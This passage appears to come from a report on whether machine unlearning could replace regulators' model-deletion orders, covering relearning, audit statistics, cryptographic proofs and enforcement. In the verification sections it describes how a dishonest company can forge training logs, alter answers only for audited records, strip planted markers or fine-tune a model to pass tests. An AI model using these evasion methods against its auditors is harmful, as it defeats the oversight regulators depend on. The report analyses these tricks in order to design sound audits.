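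The comparison models lost their safeguards even when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a model that had unlearned a subject through RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations. That model returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 50 steps of further training, while a strictly filtered model took 350 steps.

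Removing whole documents can miss short passages in otherwise harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from snippets in English web pages. They instead filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

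Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further. They filtered out the fifth of the training text with the most medical content, but at regular intervals during training they also ran a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at medicine. They then measured how much further training on medical papers a model with about 1 billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

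| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

The last method is the best of the four for someone worried about weapons, but it makes little sense as a way to comply with a deletion order. A model that learns medicine twenty times more slowly than one trained without the documents has lost more than the documents taught it. The method also uses the removed documents during training, so on a literal reading of the FTC's usual wording, the company would have developed the model "in part" with data it was supposed to leave out.

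The first row also shows that relearning speed can be misleading on its own. A model with hardly any medical training caught up after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. An investigator who saw this without knowing how the reference behaved might wrongly conclude that the model had contained hidden medical knowledge.

Filtering training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained, so a company that used unlawful data would have to train again. These studies filter by subject, whereas a deletion order usually depends on where the data came from. If Everalbum had kept a record of each photo's source, it wouldn't have needed a classifier to identify its users' photos.

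### Removal, suppression and the legal duty

Bogen and colleagues argue that discussions of unlearning confuse removal, which takes the influence of certain training data out of a model, with suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Most unlearning methods for language models aim at suppression, and the relearning experiments show how much of the data's influence can remain in the model.

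Removing data from a model's training set doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce similar content either. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photos of the character under open licences. Likewise, a model retrained without someone's medical records might infer that person's illness from the records of similar patients if a user supplied a few personal details.

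What the law requires depends on what the company did wrong. If the company used someone's data without consent, taking the data out of training may be enough, and an output filter may be irrelevant. If the complaint is about private information appearing in answers, a filter may do more good than retraining. Bogen and colleagues compare filtering with a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain results about a person from searches in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The company may even have to keep the information so that the filter can recognise what to block.

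A removal request also has to specify what to remove. If someone wants their photos taken out of an image model, the company has to decide whether that includes family pictures and photos with the person only in the background. If the list of photos to remove is incomplete, even perfect retraining would leave some of the person's data in the model.

Information removed from a model's weights may remain in the documents a chatbot searches or the notes it keeps about its users, and it may return if the developer later updates the model with more data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone can't rule out either possibility. For example, a company could remove a customer's address from the weights and then supply it to the model again from an old database.

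Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They still see some use for it if judges and regulators set reasonable expectations for imperfect methods.

### What each order was meant to remove

Whether unlearning could have replaced model deletion depends on whether the regulator wanted to remove people's records or an advantage the company had gained from them. The orders don't always state which, but the allegations and the wording give a fair indication.

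| Order | What the regulator apparently wanted to remove | Would removing memorised records have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Profiles of Facebook users, and the algorithms built from their data | No |
| Everalbum | The improvement in face recognition gained from users' photos | No |
| Kurbo and Edmodo | The benefit of children's data collected without permission | No |
| Ring | The benefit of customers' videos that staff had watched and labelled | No |
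| Rite Aid | Images of shoppers, and a system that misidentified people | Only for the images |
| Avast, X-Mode and InMarket | Products made from people's browsing or location data | Perhaps, where the product was mainly a list of individuals |
| Alipay | A scoring model built on data the company should never have received | No |
| Italy's 2023 measures for ChatGPT | False statements about individuals | Possibly, though a filter might also have been needed |

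Even if a researcher had found that no user's photo could be recovered from Everalbum's model after unlearning, that would not have shown that the company had given up what it gained from the photos. The relevant test would have been how well the unlearned model recognised strangers, compared with a reference model trained only on the public photos. If the reference model was right 80 per cent of the time and the unlearned model 88 per cent, the company would have kept eight percentage points of accuracy gained from its users' photos, unless something else explained the difference.

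The NeurIPS contest would have rewarded that result. Its final score was:

score = forgetting × (accuracy on retained photos / reference's accuracy on them) × (accuracy on new photos / reference's accuracy on them)

If an unlearned model is 88 per cent accurate on new photos and the reference model is 80 per cent accurate, the last factor is 1.1, which raises the score by a tenth. The organisers included these factors to penalise methods that damage a model, which is sensible when a few people withdraw their photos. But for a regulator trying to take away an unlawful advantage, accuracy above the reference is a warning sign.

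Distillation has the same drawback. Lee, Foote and colleagues repaired each damaged model until it reached at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or until they had used all the training data once. This works for Korean because the researchers could separate it from English. But Everalbum's model learned the same skill from its users' photos and the public photos. A new model distilled from it would learn to recognise strangers as well as the old one did, and would keep whatever part of that ability came from the Ever app. To remove only that part, the company would need the retrained reference for comparison, and it could then use the reference instead.

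Removing what a model memorised about people comes closer to removing the company's unlawful benefit when the forget set is a tiny part of the data. If the data of a few hundred children had made up a small share of the records behind a Kurbo model, a model retrained without that data would probably have performed almost identically. Removing what the original model had memorised about those children would then have left the company with very little unlawful benefit, so the argument for destroying the whole model would have to rest on deterrence.

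## Whether an outsider can verify unlearning

A regulator that wants to check a company's unlearning usually has only the finished model, the company's records and its assurance that it removed the data to be unlearned. Inspecting the weights doesn't show whether the data was removed, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Similarly, someone who knows only that a set of numbers averages 10 can't tell whether 45 was among them, since 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 also average 10.

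Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a company can hide its use of a withdrawn record by altering a neural network's training log, which they call forging. A training program usually handles examples in batches and averages their gradients. If a batch contains the withdrawn record, the company can search for another batch that lacks it but has almost the same average gradient. It then logs that batch instead and leaves every checkpoint unchanged. An inspector who reruns that step gets nearly the recorded result, so the company appears never to have used the record.

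Forging gets easier as batches grow, because averages vary less than single gradients. In a batch of 1,000, the random variation in the average is about 1/32 of the variation in one gradient, so many different batches produce nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using a program that drew random batches and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000, the rerun weights differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001.

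Researchers first proposed such logs to expose model thieves, who have only the final weights. A company that fakes unlearning has the whole genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither weights nor checkpoints can prove unlearning. The company has to show, in a way an outsider can check, that it ran a procedure that removes data. This also applies to certified unlearning, because the mathematical proof covers the method and can't show that the company used it.

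### Forging a whole dataset

In one of Thudi and colleagues' experiments, the error stayed below 0.0001 even though the substitute batches came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 digit images. This suggests that a company could pretend it had never used the other 59,000, although a whole collection of data, as in a model deletion order, should be harder to replace than a single record.

But all 60,000 digits came from the same source, and the mathematical argument also assumes that the two datasets are random samples from one population. The data covered by a deletion order is often distinctive. Alipay could hardly have found an unrelated dataset whose gradients matched those from 40 million Kakao Pay customers. Everalbum might have had more success finding a match, because it also held public photos of faces.

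*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with the tiny differences that arise from honestly repeating a training step. Replacing every record in a batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences, or 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise number format. Replacing a single record sometimes produced errors nearly as small as the honest differences. If a quarter of a company's training data is unlawful, it would have to replace about 25 records in a typical batch of 100, and an inspector would have a good chance of noticing.

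The inspector needs to know how much results can differ when a company has trained honestly. For the digit network, reruns differed by about 0.00000001 on the same type of graphics card and by up to 0.000001 on a different type. A regulator that set its threshold using its own machine could reject an honest company's log. Suliman and colleagues got exact matches on the original hardware and software after switching off an automatic speed optimisation, so a regulator could require a company to retrain that way.

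Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data could stand in for a withdrawn record. For a broad class of models, the upper limit on this volume shrinks in proportion to:

tolerance^((d − r)/2)

The tolerance is how much the forged gradient may differ from the real one, *d* is the number of values in a record, and *r* is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record hardly affects the gradient. If *d* − *r* is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter lowers the limit by a factor of 10 billion. A forger can search for substitutes instead of drawing them at random, but Dixit and colleagues argue that these substitutes would be unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

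Forging is therefore a serious problem for one record among millions and a much smaller one for a large, distinctive collection. These results cover only existing attacks and idealised data, so better forging methods may still appear.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

An auditor who can't get proof may still get strong evidence. For example, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so anyone who sees this happen has good reason to suspect the coin.

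Membership inference applies this reasoning to training data. A model usually has a lower loss on records it was trained on than on similar records it wasn't, so the auditor can use the loss as a score. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the model was never trained on the forget set. The auditor then chooses a cut-off that wrongly flags only 5 per cent of a set of records that were certainly not in the training data. This percentage is the false alarm rate. The test's power is the chance that it flags a record whose influence remains. Some records are easy for any model to predict, so more careful versions compare a record's score with its scores from other models, some trained with the record and some without it.

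An (ε, δ) certificate limits the power of any such test:

power ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ

With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, an auditor who wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest companies would catch at most about 8 per cent of such models.

This limit covers every possible test of the model, including one that combines many others. It applies only if the certificate is true, so a test may exceed it if the company left its model unchanged. An auditor whose test works far more than 8 per cent of the time has therefore refuted the claim that ε is 0.5.

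### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose unlearning has left a trace so faint that it shifts the average score of forgotten records by only 0.05 standard deviations. For a single record, this raises the chance of a flag from 5 to about 5.5 per cent, which tells the auditor almost nothing. But if the auditor averages the scores of 10,000 forgotten records and compares them with 10,000 unseen ones, most of the random variation cancels out:

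z = 0.05 / √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 3.5

A z-score is a difference divided by its expected random error. If the model had never used the forget set, a z-score this high would occur only about once in 5,000 audits. Pooling therefore suits deletion orders much better than one person's erasure request.

The calculation assumes the records are independent. If each group of 20 photos shows a single person and the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the auditor has only 500 independent observations on each side, and the z-score falls to 0.8.

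The 10,000 unseen records must also resemble the forgotten ones in every way that affects the score. Slightly blurrier photos, or photos from newer phones, could alone shift the average by 0.05 standard deviations and produce the same z-score. The larger the sample, the more easily the test detects these irrelevant differences. Everalbum's auditor would have needed photos from Ever users that the company had never used for training. A company may have set some records aside for testing, but the auditor would have to trust its account of which ones.

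### An audit that checks its own test

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show that unsuitable comparison records can badly mislead an auditor. They fine-tuned two small language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records at a time. They then retrained each one from the same starting model without 200 of those records. An accurate test should find no trace of the 200 records in the retrained models, which were never fine-tuned on them.

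Gulati and Wunder measured this with AUC. A score of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the forgotten records from the unseen ones, and scores near 0 or 1 mean it separates them well. They accepted a test only if the retrained model scored between 0.45 and 0.55. With summaries of scientific papers, both models scored about 0.47. With books, the models scored 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have wrongly flagged a company that had retrained its model properly.

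The cause was apparently that the comparison books came from a different group than the forgotten ones. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the forgotten books' group, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem and tried it on only one of the two models. A regulator that changes its test this way during a case should expect the company to object that it kept adjusting the test until it got the result it wanted.

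Gulati and Wunder list six questions that an auditor should answer separately:

| Question | What the auditor needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Current membership | Whether the released model still treats the forgotten records as familiar |
| Deletion history | Whether comparing the old and new models reveals which records the company removed |
| Targeted shift | Whether the model changed on the forgotten records as retraining would change it, and changed little on the others |
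| Utility | Whether the model still predicts other text well |
| Detector capability | How reliably the test picks out individual deleted records |
| Detector access | Which models, outputs and internal values the test requires |

Whether an outside auditor can verify unlearning depends on what the auditor can see. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the outputs or losses of the released model. The next level adds those of the model before unlearning, and the highest adds the weights and gradients of both models.

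To pass, an unlearned model had to meet four conditions. Its AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its loss on the forgotten records had to move at least half as far as retraining would move it, and its loss on the retained records could move by no more than a fifth of that distance. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, could rise by at most 10 per cent.

Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods on the scientific summaries, and none passed in any version. One method, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training, did pass the membership test on average at four of its seven strengths, but at those strengths it raised perplexity on the retained records by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. An auditor who checked only membership would have approved models that could no longer predict ordinary text.

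Normal maintenance can also look like partial unlearning. When Gulati and Wunder updated a model with 200 new records and deleted nothing, the loss on the forget set moved 13 per cent as far as it did after retraining.

Their best tests for finding individual deleted records compared the old model with the new one and had AUCs above 0.99. But when deletions are rare, even a very good test flags many records that were not deleted. If a company deleted 100 of 10,100 records, and a test found 95 of them but also flagged 1 per cent of the other 10,000, 100 of its 195 flags would be wrong. Gulati and Wunder estimated that, with one deleted record for every 100 others, between 37 and 79 per cent of flags would be correct. These errors matter less to a regulator that already has the list of deleted records than to one trying to discover which records a company removed.

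One of these tests needs only each record's loss under both models and took 0.067 seconds per record, so 10,000 records would take about 11 minutes. However, it requires the old model, so a regulator would have to let the company keep that model until the audit was over and then verify that the company had deleted it.

The study used small models, with three training runs for each combination of model and data. The data was added by fine-tuning, and the auditor knew exactly what it contained. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) goes further, calling definitions that rely on a retrained reference "generally not auditable" because the auditor usually doesn't have one. It proposes testing the model's outputs for statistical independence instead. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining a few times to validate a test, then using that test to judge methods that need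 less computation. This could work for a company that regularly receives small requests, but it saves little when a regulator issues one order for one large model.

### Testing the method on trial data

An auditor can avoid the shortage of comparable records by creating them. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, randomly divide a pool of records in half. They train a model on one half, make it unlearn that half, and keep the other half out of training. They then try to guess from the unlearned model which half each record was in. If the unlearning worked perfectly, they would be right about half the time. The more often they are right, the higher the minimum value of ε they can establish with 95 per cent confidence.

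On a collection of small photos in 100 categories, continuing to train on the other data gave a minimum ε of 81.5, and gradient ascent gave 79.5. A higher ε means a weaker guarantee, and even an ε of 10 would be almost useless. A method similar to the Newton step gave 142.5, the highest of all. It has a mathematical certificate, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which the network in the test didn't have. A company could truthfully tell a regulator that it had used a certified method even if it had removed very little.

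Low readings are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent, which has no certificate, scored only 0.17 on text from Shakespeare. A method with a valid certificate read close to zero even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. The method may have worked far better than its proof guaranteed, or the test may have been too weak to detect what remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a smaller gap between the guarantee and the reading on simple models with bowl-shaped losses, but they couldn't settle the question for neural networks.

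This approach follows Thudi and colleagues' advice to audit the procedure. It requires the auditor to run the company's training and unlearning programs many times. For most of the photo experiments, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs to calibrate the test and ten more to measure the result. A company with a small face recognition model could do this, but nobody could train a leading language model 60 times for an audit. A good result shows only that the method works on trial data, so the auditor still has to check that the company applied it to the real forget set.

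### Planted markers and dishonest companies

People who supply data can prepare for an audit by planting markers in it. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes the usual method. The data owner alters some records, for example by adding a small pattern to photos and mislabeling them, so that a model trained on them learns to connect the pattern with the wrong label. The owner later asks the company to unlearn those photos. If the model still gives that label to photos with the pattern, the company probably didn't unlearn them.

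A few markers can provide strong evidence. Suppose a model that was never trained on the marked photos would choose the planted label 10 per cent of the time, and a model trained on them would choose it 80 per cent of the time. If the owner tests five photos and complains when at least three get the planted label, the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent, and the test detects a model trained on the marked photos about 94 per cent of the time.

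The owner has to plant the markers before training, so this method wouldn't have helped a regulator investigating Everalbum afterwards. The markers work by teaching the model a mistake, which a company may reasonably treat as sabotage. *TruVRF* (2024) points out that verification becomes less accurate when the company uses standard defences against such tampering. A company could remove the markers with these defences and keep everything else the model had learned from the photos.

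A company can also cheat because it knows which records the auditor will check. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes a company that leaves its model unchanged but alters its answers for those records to resemble answers for unfamiliar data. This defeats both membership inference and planted markers. An auditor is harder to fool if they can run the weights on a separate machine instead of querying the company's server. Testing cropped or reworded versions of the records may also get around a crude filter.

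Even a regulator with access to the weights may be deceived. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest company can alter its training data and logs, and can fine-tune the final model to pass the test. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* presents one attack that defeats both marker tests and inspections that rerun the unlearning steps. A regulator should therefore keep some tests secret until the company has handed over its final weights.

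### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a company ran a stated unlearning procedure. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies them to retraining. The company first commits to its dataset and to a list marking each record as included or excluded, so that it can't change either unnoticed. After retraining, it proves that every training step used only the included records.

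The proof alone doesn't prevent forging, because a company could still choose batches that imitate the withdrawn data. Wang and colleagues remove that choice by selecting batches with random numbers that anyone can verify. A company choosing freely from 1,024 records could search about 3 × 10^23 possible batches of ten, but verifiable random numbers give it only about 103 batches in each pass through the data.

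Near-duplicates remain a problem even then. If two people uploaded the same photo and one withdrew it, the model would still learn the same thing from the other copy. The system can flag records whose gradients resemble those of the withdrawn one, but Wang and colleagues leave open what to do next, since the second person may have the right to keep their photo in the dataset.

Proving one training step took 0.94 seconds for a batch of 50, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. But the network had only four hidden neurons, far too few to recognise a face. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 100,000 steps would take about 26 hours to prove even for this network.

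Proving a short unlearning step takes less computation than proving a full retraining. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a proof that someone applied an agreed approximate unlearning method to a particular model. The proof would still be valid if that method only suppressed the data and a little further training brought it back. It also doesn't show that the company deleted the old weights, though a regulator could make the old model harder to use by requiring a valid proof each time the company updates or runs its model.

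### Inspections and fines

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, use game theory to study how much auditing is worthwhile. In their model, a company chooses ε. A smaller ε removes the data more thoroughly but makes the product worse, especially when people have withdrawn a large share of the data. An auditor chooses how many inspections to pay for. If any of them finds a problem, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly. When the company doesn't know the number of inspections in advance, the auditor's best choice is:

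inspections = ln(fine × ε / cost of one inspection) / ε

Suppose the fine is 20 and an inspection costs 1:

| Company's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97.5% |

Careless unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor needs fewer inspections when the company does a worse job. As people withdraw more data, unlearning becomes more expensive and the company does it less thoroughly. If fines are high and people have already withdrawn a lot of data, the auditor should therefore inspect less, which Lin and colleagues call an audit paradox.

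These detection rates are too optimistic. In the model, a single inspection detects an ε of 0.5 about 39 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues derive the stricter limit, which gives 8 per cent at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, but they don't use it in the model. They also assume that inspections are independent, though they acknowledge that repeated tests of one model may make the same errors. Ten independent inspections, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 40 per cent of honest companies. Even at a 40 per cent false alarm rate, the certificate limits the chance of detection to about 64 per cent, while the model's formula gives more than 99 per cent. Extra inspections add much more if inspectors examine a new run of the unlearning method each time.

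The results on fines are more useful for deletion orders. Raising the fine improves compliance quickly at first and then hardly at all. In the simulations, the improvement levelled off once the fine was about twice the cost of an inspection, though that figure comes from a digit classifier with only 7,850 weights. Everalbum already risked large penalties for keeping a model, so a higher chance of detection would probably have deterred it more than a larger fine. Regulators also have to be willing to impose fines. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3 per cent of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

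Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor always does better by announcing the number of inspections in advance. But in their model, income from fines counts toward the auditor's success. An auditor that cares enough about this income will announce fewer inspections, and the company will then unlearn less thoroughly. A legislature could avoid this by judging the auditor on compliance alone.

### What an unlearning order would have to specify

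An order to "unlearn the data" would be open to the objection in *LabMD* that it set no clear standard. To be enforceable, it would have to settle at least six points:

| Point | What the order would have to state |
|---|---|
| Forget set | The exact records, and whether they include duplicates, edited copies and data computed from them |
| Reference | Which retrained model the company must match, or what replaces it if retraining costs too much |
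| Test | The scores, the comparison records, and any further training or compression before testing |
| Threshold | The largest difference allowed and the acceptable error rates |
| Access | Whether the auditor gets outputs, both sets of weights, or the ability to rerun training |
| Payment | Who pays for the reference, the computing and the auditor |

The threshold needs particular care because a weak test is easy to pass. If the Kurbo order had covered 300 children and an auditor had compared them with 300 others, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 95 per cent power could have detected only shifts of about 0.27 standard deviations or more. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would have required about 8,700 children in each group. A company could pass the smaller audit even if most of the data's influence remained.

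A regulator could deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. The company would have to show with 95 per cent confidence that any remaining difference was below the threshold, rather than passing unless the auditor found a difference. A small or poorly chosen sample would then count against the company, which has better access to the data. Gulati and Wunder's range of 0.45 to 0.55 doesn't reverse the burden, since they describe it as an engineering tolerance and not a statistical test of equivalence.

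The choice of test also depends on what the regulator wants removed. Membership inference may suit an order about private records, but an order like Everalbum's would need the comparison of accuracy on strangers' faces.

Thudi and colleagues expect verification to cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator those users trust could pay for it. The regulator could charge the cost to the company that broke the law, provided the regulator chose the auditor. If the bill included retraining the full model as a reference, unlearning would not save the company any money.
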